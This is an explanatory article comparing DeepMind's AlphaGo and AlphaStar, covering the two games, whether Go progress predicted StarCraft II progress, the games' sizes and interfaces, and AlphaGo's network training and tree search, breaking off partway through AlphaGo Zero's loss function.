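# AlphaGo and AlphaStar compared: how the two systems differ and whether progress in Go predicted progress in StarCraft II

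## What are AlphaGo and AlphaStar?

AlphaGo and AlphaStar are game-playing programs from DeepMind, a London AI lab owned by Google. AlphaGo plays Go, which researchers long regarded as the hardest classic board game for computers. It first beat a professional in October 2015, and by early 2017 the best human players could no longer win a game against it. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a video game in which two players build up economies and armies and fight in real time. It beat professionals in December 2018 and reached the game's top league in 2019. Many people who watched its first wins remembered AlphaGo's rise and expected AlphaStar to repeat it. Whether AlphaGo's record justified that expectation depends on how similar the two games and the two programs are.

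### The two games

In Go, two players, Black and White, compete for territory by taking turns placing stones on the empty intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones do not move once placed. The empty points next to a stone are its liberties, and touching stones of the same colour form a group that shares liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the whole group and removes it from the board. The game ends when both players pass. In the scoring that Brunner describes in an introduction to the rules, each player gets one point for every vacant point inside their territory and one for every captured stone, and the higher total wins. Because Black has the advantage of moving first, White gets extra points, usually 7.5 in tournaments, and the half point prevents draws.

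In Go, both players see the whole board and chance plays no part, so anyone who knows the rules can work out the exact position after any series of moves. Judging who is winning is much harder. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, attributes Go's difficulty to the enormous number of possible continuations and the difficulty of evaluating a position. According to the paper, people had previously thought that a program's win over a professional was at least a decade away.

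In StarCraft II, made by Blizzard Entertainment, players act at the same time rather than taking turns. Competitive games are usually one against one, and each player starts with a small base and a few workers. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) turned the game into a test bed for researchers. Their paper, *StarCraft II*, reduces winning to four steps: gather resources (minerals and a gas), construct production buildings, amass an army, and eliminate all of the opponent's buildings. The steps overlap and draw on the same resources. A player who builds extra workers early will have more resources later but a weaker army at first, and an opponent who built soldiers instead may attack before the extra resources come in. The build order is the sequence in which a player constructs the first buildings and units. Players use the word macro for running the economy, production and overall strategy,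 and micro for steering individual units in battle.

Players do all this in real time. Most make between 30 and 300 actions a minute, roughly in line with their skill, and professionals often briefly exceed 500. Thinking about the economy leaves less time for a battle elsewhere on the map.

Players also cannot see any part of the map where they have no units. Because of this "fog of war", they must send units to find out what the opponent is doing, which is called scouting. A player who scouts a Dark Shrine, for example, learns that a Protoss opponent can soon field Dark Templar, soldiers that are invisible to an enemy without the right detection equipment. A player who never scouted may lose to them. Game theorists call this a game of imperfect information, unlike Go, which is a game of perfect information.

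In StarCraft II, each player picks one of three races: Terran, Protoss or Zerg. Each race has its own units and buildings and calls for different strategies against each opposing race, and professionals tend to specialise in one. Some games run to an hour, but a typical one lasts about ten minutes, according to the main AlphaStar paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019). Battle.net, the official server, sorts players by rating into seven leagues, from Bronze up to Grandmaster.

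### The ingredients of the two programs

Both programs use neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers that are tuned during training until the outputs are useful. A policy network takes the current situation and gives a probability to each possible action. In a Go position, it might give 40 percent to one corner point, 25 percent to another, and almost nothing to most of the rest. A value network takes the current situation and estimates who will win. For the same position, it might return a number equivalent to a 70 percent chance for Black.

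There are two main ways to train a policy. Imitation learning, which the papers also call supervised learning, trains it to predict what human players did in recorded games. DeepMind trained AlphaGo's policy network this way on positions from an online Go server, adjusting it to make the human's actual move more probable. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the results of its own games, making the moves from a game more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. This is called self-play when the policy plays against itself or a copy of itself. AlphaGo's policy network, for instance, played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself.

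During a game, AlphaGo chooses moves using tree search, which looks ahead by trying out sequences of moves. It follows many possible continuations (a move, a likely reply, an answer to that reply), scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move its search visited most often. AlphaGo uses a variant called Monte Carlo tree search, which combines the results of many such trials and tries moves more often if they have looked good so far.

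The first AlphaGo trained a policy network to imitate human moves, improved it through self-play, and used the self-play games to train a value network. During a match, it searched with both networks. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) then described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play, learned without human games, merged the two networks into one, and used tree search in training as well as in matches.

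AlphaStar also began with imitation and went on to reinforcement learning, but it trained against a league of current agents and frozen copies of earlier ones. During a game, its policy network chooses actions many times a minute without search. Vinyals and colleagues note that both programs learned their first policy from human games, and that AlphaGo then used that policy to guide tree search.

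### A timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5–9 October 2015 | AlphaGo plays Fan Hui, the European champion |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo plays Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in Seoul |
| January 2017 | AlphaGo Master plays leading professionals online |
| August 2017 | DeepMind and Blizzard release the StarCraft II learning environment |
| October 2017 | DeepMind publishes AlphaGo Zero |
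| December 2018 | AlphaStar plays the professionals TLO and MaNa in private |
| 24 January 2019 | DeepMind shows those matches to the public |
| July 2019 | DeepMind and Blizzard announce that AlphaStar will play on the European ladder |
| 30 October 2019 | *Nature* publishes the AlphaStar paper online |

The versions differ a good deal in strength, so their names matter. DeepMind's researchers use AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee for the programs that played Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, AlphaGo Master for the one that played online in January 2017, and AlphaGo Zero for the one that learned without human games. AlphaStar has two main versions. The January 2019 version played one race on one map and could take in everything visible to its units at once. AlphaStar Final, the subject of the October 2019 paper, played all three races, looked at the map through a movable camera as a person does, and had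 tighter limits on its rate of action. Its public tests began in July, as shown in the table. Players had to opt in, and most would not know they were facing a program, according to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*.

### The inference from Go to StarCraft

People who think progress in Go predicts progress in StarCraft II argue from AlphaGo's record. Within two years, AlphaGo beat a strong professional, then one of the greatest players alive, then every professional it met, and DeepMind then trained a stronger program without human games. AlphaStar comes from the same laboratory, uses much the same kind of learning, and has also begun by beating professionals. They therefore expect it to go on to beat everyone, and then to learn the game from scratch.

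An early comparison of the two systems appeared on a forum for Go players. On the day of the January 2019 broadcast, pookpooi, in *AlphaStar [DeepMind's StarCraft II AI]* wondered whether the new program would follow "DeepMind's formula": beat the European champion, beat the world champion, win 60 online games in a row against top professionals, publish an "AlphaStar Zero" that learns from scratch, and finish with one program that plays at least three e-sports. Once the results were out, pookpooi found that events had unfolded "almost exactly" as with AlphaGo. TLO, a Zerg specialist who had to play Protoss, corresponded to Fan Hui, and MaNa, playing his own race, was the stronger opponent who came next. AlphaStar had lost one live exhibition game to MaNa, and pookpooi expected DeepMind to respond with something like AlphaGo Master.

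*An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* (Irpan, 2019) offers an explanation for the expectation. Irpan, who works on machine learning for robots, observed that large reinforcement learning projects tend either to fail outright or to become very good once they have enough computing power. He had seen few that started to work and then stalled at a disappointing level. On this view, getting a program to learn at all is harder than improving it from decent to professional play. AlphaStar seemed to fit this pattern. The first success took almost three years of research, but the agents that beat TLO had trained for about seven days, and another seven days of training was enough to beat MaNa.

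Irpan predicted that if DeepMind took away the program's view of the whole map and added no other restriction, AlphaStar would within a year beat any professional in a best-of-five series, with any combination of races and on any set of maps. If DeepMind also capped AlphaStar's bursts of rapid action, he still put the chance above one half. He was confident partly because progress had surprised him. In 2016, just after the Lee Sedol match, he had guessed that a win over a StarCraft professional would take five to ten years. When the July tests were announced, he became more confident still and expected AlphaStar to beat everyone it met, as he later recalled in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* (Irpan, 2019).

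### The counter-argument

People who doubted the inference made four points against it, which lean on one another.

DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, lists the difficulties that StarCraft II adds to a game like Go: hidden information, continuous time, long delays between a decision and its result, a vast range of possible actions, and no single best strategy. In 2017, Vinyals and colleagues had tested established reinforcement learning agents on StarCraft II. The agents made no significant progress on the full game, although they reached a novice's level on small exercises taken from it.

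The doubters also pointed to AlphaStar's reliance on imitating human players. AlphaGo Zero had shown that human games were unnecessary in Go, but DeepMind's October announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), said that without some prior knowledge a system would have almost no chance of developing successful strategies in an environment as complex as StarCraft. They argued that a program that has to borrow its openings from people is not obviously on its way to an AlphaStar Zero, which would learn without human games, and that it may be weak wherever human examples are scarce.

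AlphaStar does not use tree search, which was central to AlphaGo and let it test a move before making it. One commenter in the online discussion *AlphaStar impressive for RL progress not for AGI progress* thought the number of available actions, the length of the game and the hidden information were each enough to rule out Monte Carlo tree search in StarCraft. Vinyals and colleagues present the lack of search as a strength, because it means the program does not need an accurate model of the game.

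Critics in that discussion acknowledged that AlphaStar had superb micro and a productive economy, but thought its macro planning was weak. In their view, it carried out a handful of sound builds but adapted them too little to what the opponent was doing. One critic first claimed that it didn't scout enemy buildings, but withdrew the claim after seeing examples and concluded that it scouted less well than it did other things.

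Some of the critics' four points depend on others. The critics argue that the size of StarCraft makes search impractical and human examples necessary, and they attribute the limited planning to the lack of search and the reliance on builds copied from human players. Showing that search is feasible in StarCraft, or that a program can learn the game from scratch, would therefore weaken more than one point.

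### Three claims inside one inference

"AlphaStar should do the same" contains three separate claims, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

One way progress in Go could predict progress in StarCraft II is that the techniques that produced strong play in Go also work in StarCraft II. This claim is not about timing, and it can be partly true because AlphaGo combined several techniques. Someone may believe that imitation followed by reinforcement learning transfers but doubt that tree search or learning from scratch does. A commenter in *AlphaStar impressive for RL progress not for AGI progress* saw no difference in principle between strategy in the two games, but expected StarCraft to need larger networks to reach a similar level, without committing to how long that would take.

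Another is that the speed of progress carries over. AlphaGo went from its match with Fan Hui to the online wins of AlphaGo Master in 15 months and to AlphaGo Zero in 24. Counted from AlphaStar's first professional wins in December 2018, the same intervals end in March 2020 and December 2020. Irpan's one-year forecast, which ran to February 2020, was for slightly faster progress. The estimated rate depends heavily on the starting point, though. Irpan also counted from AlphaGo's first win over Lee Sedol to the announcement of the MaNa match, which puts the step from Go to StarCraft II at just under three years. Extrapolating from that interval gives a very different curve from extrapolating from AlphaStar's last two weeks of training.

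The remaining claim is that StarCraft ends where Go did, first with a program that people practically never beat and then with one that reaches that level without human games. The first could happen without the second. The forum poster listed both, while Irpan forecast only the first and remarked that there is usually little reason to give up a head start from human play except as a deliberate research challenge. In Go, the speed at which a player places a stone doesn't affect how good the move is, but a StarCraft program that may act without limit can win through speed and precision alone. The claim that a StarCraft program is better than every human therefore has a definite meaning only once someone has fixed how fast the program may act and how much of the map it may see, so Irpan made two forecasts, one for each set of rules.

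AlphaStar's lack of tree search is mainly evidence against the claim that methods from Go would carry over to StarCraft II, and the size of the game is mainly evidence against the claim that progress would be as fast. AlphaStar's dependence on human games weakens the hope of an AlphaStar Zero that learns without them. Its weak macro planning makes it less likely to beat the strongest professionals, because they are the most likely to notice a gap in its strategy and exploit it.

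## How much larger a problem is StarCraft II than Go?

People who doubt that progress in Go predicts progress in StarCraft II usually begin with size. StarCraft II is vastly larger than Go by any count of possible games, but it is much less clear whether the count measures difficulty, because much of the extra size comes from slightly different ways to give the same order.

The Go figures in the table below come from the 2016 AlphaGo paper by Silver and colleagues. The StarCraft figures describe the game as AlphaStar plays it. They come from the 2019 *Nature* paper by Vinyals and colleagues and from *AlphaStar Unplugged* by Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023), which sets up a benchmark for programs that learn only from recordings of human games.

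| | Go | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|
| Choices per decision | about 250 legal moves | about 10^26 possible actions |
| Decisions per game | about 150 for both players together | about 1,250 for each player |
| Information | both players see everything | players see only what their own units see |
| Timing | players take turns | both players act at once, in steps of 45 milliseconds |
| Chance | none | very little |
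| Reward | win or loss at the end | win, loss or draw at the end |

Most of the unpredictability in StarCraft II comes from the opponent, according to Mathieu and colleagues. The 2017 environment paper by Vinyals and colleagues describes the engine's randomness as mainly cosmetic, and researchers can control it by fixing the random seed.

Neither game gives any reward until it is over. A Go player makes about 75 moves before the result arrives and a StarCraft player about 1,250, so it is harder in StarCraft to work out which decisions won or lost the game. This difficulty showed up in the 2017 experiments, where agents that trained only on wins and losses never beat the easiest built-in opponent. The best of them avoided defeat by lifting Terran buildings into the air, out of reach, until the 30-minute limit passed. The researchers also tried rewarding the game's running score, which rises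 as a player collects resources, but most of those agents left their first workers mining and built nothing else.

### Working out the sizes

Silver and colleagues estimate the number of possible games as b^d, where b is the number of legal moves in a typical position and d is the number of moves in a game. For Go, b is about 250 and d about 150, which gives 250^150, or about 10^360, sequences of moves.

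An average two-player StarCraft II game lasts about 11 minutes, or about 15,000 steps of the game engine, but players do nothing in most of those steps. Mathieu and colleagues kept only the steps in which the player acted, which shortened the record 12-fold to about 1,250 decisions. With 10^26 options at each decision, one player has 10^(26 × 1,250), or about 10^32,500, possible sequences of choices. One Go player, who makes half of the 150 moves in a game, has about 10^180. Counting both StarCraft players doubles the exponent to 65,000.

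In an older paper, *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues gave an even larger estimate for the original StarCraft of 1998, which is much the same game. They assumed that a player controls 50 to 200 units, each with about ten sensible actions at any moment, which gives between 10^50 and 10^200 combined choices. They counted each of the 36,000 frames in a 25-minute game as a decision, which gives between 10^1,800,000 and 10^7,200,000 possible sequences of moves. They also estimated the number of possible situations. Placing 400 units on a map of 128 by 128 squares alone allows about 10^1,685 arrangements, while Go has around 10^170 positions.

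The exponents of two reasonable counts therefore differ by a factor of at least 55. The larger count assumes that a player could give every unit a new order every 42 milliseconds, which no person does.

### Why size is a poor measure of difficulty

Many of the 10^26 possible actions have nearly the same effect. Vinyals and colleagues report in *Nature* that distinct actions can lead to similar or even identical behaviour, which made a standard training correction inefficient. For example, an order to move an army names one of 256 × 256 = 65,536 points on the map, and the neighbouring point would usually do just as well. Suppose the game treated each block of 8 × 8 points as a single destination. If every decision had a destination, this change alone would divide the number of possible sequences by 64^1,250, or about 10^2,258. That factor is far larger than the number of possible move sequences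 in Go, yet players would hardly notice the change outside close fighting. Neighbouring moves are less often interchangeable in Go, since a stone placed one point to the left may fail to save a group that is down to its last liberty.

Once a game is too large to search completely, its size is a poor guide to how hard it is to play well. Chess, with about 35 legal moves per turn and games of about 80 moves, has some 10^124 possible sequences. That is far too many to examine, yet IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The figure for Go has over 200 more zeros, but AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov, because its two networks chose and judged those positions so well.

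A program mostly needs to know which options are worth considering, and human play gives strong hints. AlphaGo's policy network predicted the expert's actual move 57 percent of the time, out of roughly 250 candidates. StarCraft players are also quite predictable in places. In the 800,000 human games that the 2017 paper used, 43 percent of all actions only moved the camera. AlphaStar's network also doesn't have to compare all 10^26 options at once, because it chooses a type of action from several hundred, then the units, then the target, and so on.

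StarCraft is still a large problem because a game involves 1,250 decisions with delayed effects. But an exponent of 32,500 is no reason to think that StarCraft is 90 times harder than Go, or harder by any other particular amount.

### How the interface changes the problem

The count also depends on how a program gives its orders. The environment that DeepMind and Blizzard released in 2017 included an imitation of the human interface. An agent saw the map as a set of simplified images, moved a camera to look at one part of it, and selected units by clicking on a point or drawing a box before giving an order. Vinyals and colleagues estimated that this allowed about 10^8 possibilities per action. The release also included a "raw" interface, which lists all visible units with their properties and lets a program command any of them by its identifier, without moving a camera or selecting units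 first. Vinyals and colleagues considered this "cheating" in comparisons with people, because it gives a program significant additional information.

AlphaStar plays through the raw interface, and AlphaStar Final's camera is simulated on top of it. One action can select any group of units at once, which accounts for most of the 10^26 possible actions at each step. A person may need several clicks to do the same thing, so the raw interface is easier to use even though it offers more possible actions per step.

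*Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021), which draws on a small-scale reproduction of AlphaStar, works this out for a small example, the opening of a Protoss game. The player wants as many workers as possible, but the game limits how many units a player may have, so the player must also occasionally build a Pylon, which raises the limit.

- Through the human interface, placing a building takes three actions: move the camera, select a worker, and choose the spot. Each action combines one of 5 types with one of 65,536 points. Three in a row give (5 × 65,536)^3, or about 3.5 × 10^16, sequences.
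- Through the raw interface, one action is enough. It combines 4 types, 64 units and 65,536 points, which gives 16.8 million possibilities.
- With macro actions, which are ready-made commands that a programmer has written beforehand, there are 3 options: build a worker, build a Pylon, or do nothing.

The game and the best opening are the same in all three cases. But the 3 understates the difficulty of the problem, because the programmer who wrote the macro actions has already solved the part that those actions hide.

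Liu also trained agents on a simplified version of this task. Each attempt lasted up to 4,500 game steps, a little over three minutes of play, and the agent earned a reward for every extra worker. The agent with raw actions improved quickly within 100 attempts, while the one with human-style actions did not improve even with three times as much training. The experiment was small, with results averaged over three runs, and the human-style agent may have had unsuitable settings because the tuning runs that Liu plots all use the raw interface. Still, the result fits DeepMind's experience in 2017, when its own agents had to use the human-style interface and could not win a game.

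Estimates differ even for the raw interface. In another comparison, Liu multiplies the raw options and gets about 2.5 × 10^15 per step, one 40-billionth of DeepMind's figure, mainly because Liu counts only choices of a single unit, while DeepMind counts every possible group of units.

Liu concludes that AlphaStar solved part of the problem that the 2017 paper had set. This seems right about the controls. In October 2019, DeepMind described AlphaStar as the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport "without any game restrictions". That is a fair description of the rules, but AlphaStar never had to find a unit on a screen and click on it. The *Nature* paper acknowledges that AlphaStar could select its own units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can, and target places outside the camera more accurately.

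The simulated camera restored some of the difficulty by hiding certain details of enemy units outside the view. Vinyals and colleagues found that agents trained only by imitation won 96 percent of games against the game's built-in "elite" opponent without the camera and 87 percent with it. The professional player TLO, who had joined the project and is an author of the paper, judged the final conditions fair. Liu's complaint, however, is mainly that the problem was changed, not that the match was unfair. This complaint has no counterpart in Go, because naming a point on the board is the entire action.

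### Is StarCraft the greater challenge?

Before AlphaStar, researchers had little doubt that StarCraft II was a larger problem than Go. Robertson and Watson (2014) wrote in *A Review of Real-Time Strategy Game AI* that such games exceed Go by at least an order of magnitude in possible states, available actions, actions per game and actions per minute. In 2017 Vinyals and colleagues called StarCraft II a "new grand challenge" for reinforcement learning. That August the journalist Tom Simonite wrote in *Wired* that a win by a program would be "a far greater achievement than DeepMind's conquest of Go".

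The best evidence that StarCraft is the larger problem is how badly programs played it. Ontañón and colleagues report that on one ladder for the original StarCraft, the best programs ranked between D and D+, average amateurs between C+ and B, and professionals between A− and A+. The best Go programs had already reached strong amateur level before AlphaGo. A StarCraft program would therefore have to improve more than a Go program did to beat professionals.

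This shows that StarCraft was harder for existing methods, many of which relied on hand-written rules. It is weaker evidence about large neural networks trained on many games, an approach nobody had yet applied successfully to the full game. David Churchill, who ran a StarCraft tournament for programs, estimated in 2017 that a win over a human would take five years, though he noted that AlphaGo had beaten expectations. AlphaStar beat TLO and MaNa 16 months later, under the looser conditions of the January version.

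After those wins, some people suspected that StarCraft was strategically shallower than it had looked. On this view, the number of good plans is limited, and the player who executes one faster and with fewer mistakes usually wins. The enormous number of possible games would then come mainly from the many ways to execute a plan, and machines have the advantage in execution.

In their survey, Ontañón and colleagues estimate that players change what individual units are doing about every second, their tactics about every 30 seconds, and their overall strategy about every three minutes. An 11-minute game would then contain around four changes of strategy and about twenty changes of tactics, and nearly all of its 1,250 decisions would be execution. In Go, each of a player's 75 or so moves can affect the plan for the whole board. These are rough estimates for the original StarCraft, but they suggest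 that counting decisions greatly exaggerates the amount of strategy in the game.

Liu reports that some people think the real-time pace makes StarCraft harder than Go for a program, because it has to process a complicated scene in a fraction of a second. Others think the pace makes StarCraft easier, because a program can act faster and more precisely than any person.

The history of StarCraft programs counts against the strongest version of the second opinion. According to the *Nature* paper, the most successful earlier programs could make tens of thousands of actions per minute or see the entire map at once, yet none had beaten a professional or even a high-level casual player. Speed might still be enough when combined with competent play, but even a few strategic choices can be difficult when each depends on what the opponent is hiding.

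### What stands in the way of AlphaGo's method

AlphaGo's method would not suit StarCraft II even if the game had a manageable number of actions, for reasons that have little to do with size.

AlphaGo's search starts from the current position, but a StarCraft player does not know the current position. The same view of the map could hide twenty enemy soldiers or none. Silver and colleagues explain that in a game of perfect information, every position has one definite value under perfect play, which AlphaGo's value network tries to estimate. In StarCraft, the value of an attack depends on what is out of sight and on what the opponent believes. In Liu's example, a player lets the enemy see unit A in production, the enemy builds unit B to defeat it, and the player then fields unit C, which defeats B.

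A program could make several guesses about the opponent's hidden army and search from each one. But each search would treat its guess as known, so it would assign no value to scouting or bluffing.

Search also requires a way to compute the result of a move. In Go, the rules give the next position exactly and almost instantly. AlphaGo's fastest policy chooses a move in 2 microseconds, so it can play out 150 moves in about 0.3 milliseconds. In the 2017 paper's tests, StarCraft II ran at 200 to 700 steps per second on a full-sized map, using a single processor thread. At that speed, an average game takes between 21 and 75 seconds, at least 70,000 times as long as the Go playout.

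Even if a program stopped each simulation early and used a value network to evaluate the position, it would have little time to search. AlphaStar waits on average only 370 milliseconds between observations. In that time the engine could simulate between 3 and 12 seconds of play along a single sequence of actions, whereas a tree search would ideally try thousands of sequences.

The alternative is to write a faster approximation of the game. Robertson and Watson explain that the original StarCraft almost forced researchers to do this, because they could not set its engine to a chosen situation or make it skip its slow calculations. Churchill and colleagues built a battle simulator called SparCraft, which left out collisions between units and their acceleration. Inside the simulator, their search program won 92 percent of evenly matched battles against scripted opponents. The simulator predicted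 that the program would also win every scenario against the original game's built-in AI, but in the actual game it won 84 percent. It did worst where units had to hit and run, which depends on the movement that the simulator had simplified. The program also had only 5 milliseconds per frame to search, and it became too slow with more than eight units a side.

Finally, StarCraft II has no turns. Both players choose actions at the same time, so each step of a search would have to consider pairs of actions, 10^52 of them without pruning. Many actions also take time to complete, and the opponent can respond while they are under way. If a program has not chosen an action within about 45 milliseconds, the game continues without one. AlphaGo had about five seconds per move in its tournament against other programs.

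Time pressure is an obstacle only during a match. In training, as Liu points out, the engine can wait until each player has chosen an action, which makes StarCraft rather like a turn-based game. A program could then search for as long as its computers allow and learn from the result, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. It would still have to infer what the fog of war hides, and it would need a simulator fast enough to make the search worthwhile.

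## How does AlphaGo choose moves and learn?

No program can follow all of the roughly 10^360 continuations of a Go game, so AlphaGo searches a tiny part of them and uses its networks to choose that part. The policy network limits how many moves the search considers in each position. The value network limits how far ahead the search has to look by estimating the winner of an unfinished game. Earlier Go programs had used both shortcuts, but Silver and colleagues point out that those programs' policies and value functions were shallow, such as weighted sums of simple board features. The 2016 program instead used deep networks, trained in several stages. It had four trained components by the time of the match against Fan Hui.

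| Component | What it learned from | Its job during a match |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy network | 28.4 million positions from strong players' games on the KGS server | suggests moves to the search |
| Self-play policy network | about 1.3 million games against its own earlier versions | none, but it produced the value network's training games |
| Value network | 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game | estimates the winner |
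| Rollout policy | 8 million positions from human games on the Tygem server | plays very fast games to the end |

### The policy network

The policy network treats the board as an image of 19 × 19 pixels. A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel, while AlphaGo's image has 48, each 0 or 1. They encode features such as whose stone is on a point, how many liberties its group has, how long ago a player placed it, and how many stones a move there would capture. Nearly all of these features follow directly from the rules of Go.

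Thirteen layers process the image. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the board, and each filter computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside its window. The weights are the same everywhere, so what the network learns about a shape in one corner also applies in the other three. The first layer uses windows of 5 × 5 points and the next eleven use 3 × 3, so stones up to 13 points away can affect the result for each point. The last layer produces one number per point and converts those numbers into probabilities that add up to 1.

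In the imitation stage, the network receives a position s from a recorded game and the move a that the human played. Training changes the weights σ in proportion to ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂σ, the direction that most quickly raises the log probability of the human's move. The logarithm makes the correction larger when the network gave that move a lower probability. This stage took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors.

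The best version of AlphaGo's policy network predicted the expert's move in 57.0 percent of test positions, compared with 44.4 percent for the best result from any other group. To reach that accuracy, it had to average its output over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds per position. The network used in the match against Fan Hui was smaller, predicted 55.4 percent of moves, and took about 5 milliseconds. Without search, the larger network won 69 percent of its games against the match network. Inside AlphaGo's search, it won only 5 percent because the search could examine far fewer positions in the same time.

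### Learning from wins and losses

Predicting human moves is a different goal from winning, so in the second stage a copy of the imitation network plays games in batches of 128 against an opponent drawn at random from a pool of its own earlier versions. The current version joins the pool every 500 batches. Training only against the latest version risks overfitting, meaning the network learns to beat that one opponent rather than to play well.

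After each batch, the policy gradient method changes the weights ρ in proportion to z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ, where z is +1 if the player who made the move won and −1 if that player lost. Apart from the factor z, this is the formula from the imitation stage. Training therefore makes the program's own moves more likely after a win, as it earlier did with the expert's moves, and less likely after a loss.

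The method is crude because it reinforces every move in a won game equally, including blunders. It works because, over many games, good moves turn up more often in wins than in losses. Silver and colleagues ran the stage a second time, subtracting the value network's estimate from z. A win from a position scored at 0.9 then counts for 0.1, while a win from a position scored at −0.5 counts for 1.5. This gave a small improvement. After one day of self-play, the new network beat the imitation network in over 80 percent of games.

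### The value network

The value network has a similar structure but returns a single number from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). Ideally it would give the result under perfect play, but that is unknown for most positions, so Silver and colleagues trained it to predict the winner when the self-play policy network plays both sides.

DeepMind first trained the value network on complete human games, but it predicted the results of new games poorly. The KGS collection has 29.4 million positions from only 160,000 games, so about 184 positions share each result, and successive positions differ by one stone. The network could therefore do well in training by memorising the results of individual games. Its mean squared error, the average of (z − v)² where z is the game's result and v is the network's prediction, was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones.

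To reduce this memorising, the training set used only one position from each game, which meant generating 30 million games. In each game, the program picked a random move number U between 1 and 450. The imitation network played the first U − 1 moves, the program chose the next move completely at random, and the self-play network then played both sides to the end. The training set received only the position just after the random move, labelled with the winner. The imitation network and the random move made the positions more varied, while the label still recorded the result of play by the stronger self-play network. This discarded over 99 percent of the positions in a typical game, but the error was 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the memorising had almost stopped.

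The rollout policy is a much simpler function. It scores a move by matching small patterns of stones around that move and around the opponent's previous one. It predicts the expert's move only 24.2 percent of the time, but it is fast enough for one processor thread to play about 1,000 complete games a second from an empty board. The rules determine the exact winner of each game.

### What happens in one simulation

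During a match, AlphaGo builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. For every move in the tree it stores three numbers:

- P, the probability that the imitation policy network gave the move
- N, the number of simulations that have passed through it
- Q, the average result of those simulations, on the scale from −1 to +1 and from the point of view of the player making the move

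Each simulation then has four steps.

1. Selection: starting at the root, the search follows the move with the highest Q + u, then does the same in the next position, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: if enough simulations have reached that edge position (about 40 in the Fan Hui match), it becomes part of the tree, and the policy network supplies P for each legal move there.
3. Evaluation: the value network scores the position, and the rollout policy plays one fast game from it to the end.
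4. Backup: every move on the path adds 1 to its N and averages the new score into its Q.

The term u is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), so it is larger for moves that the policy network favours and shrinks as simulations try them.

Suppose the constant of proportionality is 1 and there are two candidate moves. Move A has a Q of 0.50, a P of 0.6 and 9 visits, so it scores 0.50 + 0.6/10 = 0.56. Move B has a Q of 0.45, a P of 0.3 and 1 visit, so it scores 0.45 + 0.3/2 = 0.60. The next simulation explores B, even though A has the better average. B's bonus then drops to 0.10. If the simulation returns 0.15, B's average drops to 0.30 and its score to 0.40, so the search goes back to A. If it returns 0.65, B's average rises to 0.55 and its score to 0.65, so the search tries B again.

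In the real program, the multiplier is 5 × √(total visits to the position). After 10 visits it is about 16, so the bonus outweighs the averages and the search spreads out. After 1,000 visits, 700 of them to A and 300 to B, the bonuses would be only about 0.14 and 0.16, and the choice would depend mostly on the averages. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, calls the constant of 5 high, since most earlier Go programs used values below 0.75. AlphaGo could explore this much because its bonus goes mainly to moves that strong players might choose.

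The score from the evaluation step is V = (1 − λ)·v + λ·z, where v is the value network's estimate, z is the result of the fast game, and λ is 0.5. If the value network gives 0.3 and the fast game ends in a loss (z = −1), V is −0.35. A single fast game is weak evidence, but the search plays many of them for a promising move. The two terms also have different faults. The value network estimates how strong play would end but can misjudge a position, while a fast game gives an exact final score but is played weakly. Silver and colleagues found that the equal mix won at least 95 percent of games against versions that used only one of the two.

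When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because that move has been checked repeatedly, often thousands of times, while the move with the highest average value may have had only two lucky visits. If the most visited move and the highest-valued move differ, the program searches for longer.

AlphaGo's search takes its move probabilities from the imitation network because the program played better that way, even though the self-play network easily beats the imitation network. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose from a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one and leaves the search less to compare. Plaat thinks this still needs a fuller explanation. The value network, by contrast, worked better when it was trained on games played by the stronger self-play network.

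### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

The AlphaGo system published in 2016 used search only after training. The version that played Lee Sedol also used it during training, because its value network learned from fast games that AlphaGo played with search, and the team repeated this process several times. Silver and colleagues then built all of AlphaGo Zero's training around learning from games played with search.

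AlphaGo Zero has a single network with two outputs. For a position s, the network gives a probability p for each of 362 options (361 points and a pass) and a value v. Its input is only the positions of the stones over the last eight turns and the colour of the player to move. In a separate comparison, merging the move-prediction and value networks into one made move prediction slightly worse but reduced the error in the value and added around 600 points to AlphaGo's rating.

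Merging the policy and value networks also helped reduce overfitting. When Silver and colleagues trained the combined network on human games, with the value error given only a hundredth of its usual weight, the value error was 0.177 on training games and 0.185 on new ones. The shared layers also have to predict moves, which they can't do by memorising who won each game.

The program starts with random weights and plays against itself. It runs 1,600 simulations per move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The simulations follow the same Q + u rule but use no rollouts, and each new position joins the tree as soon as the network has evaluated it. The program then turns the visit counts into probabilities, written π. If three moves received 800, 600 and 200 visits, their probabilities are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125.

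For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks each move at random according to π, so that games differ. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the root, so that the search can explore moves to which the network gives a low probability. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and the program stores each position as training data with its π and the result z for the player to move.

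Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

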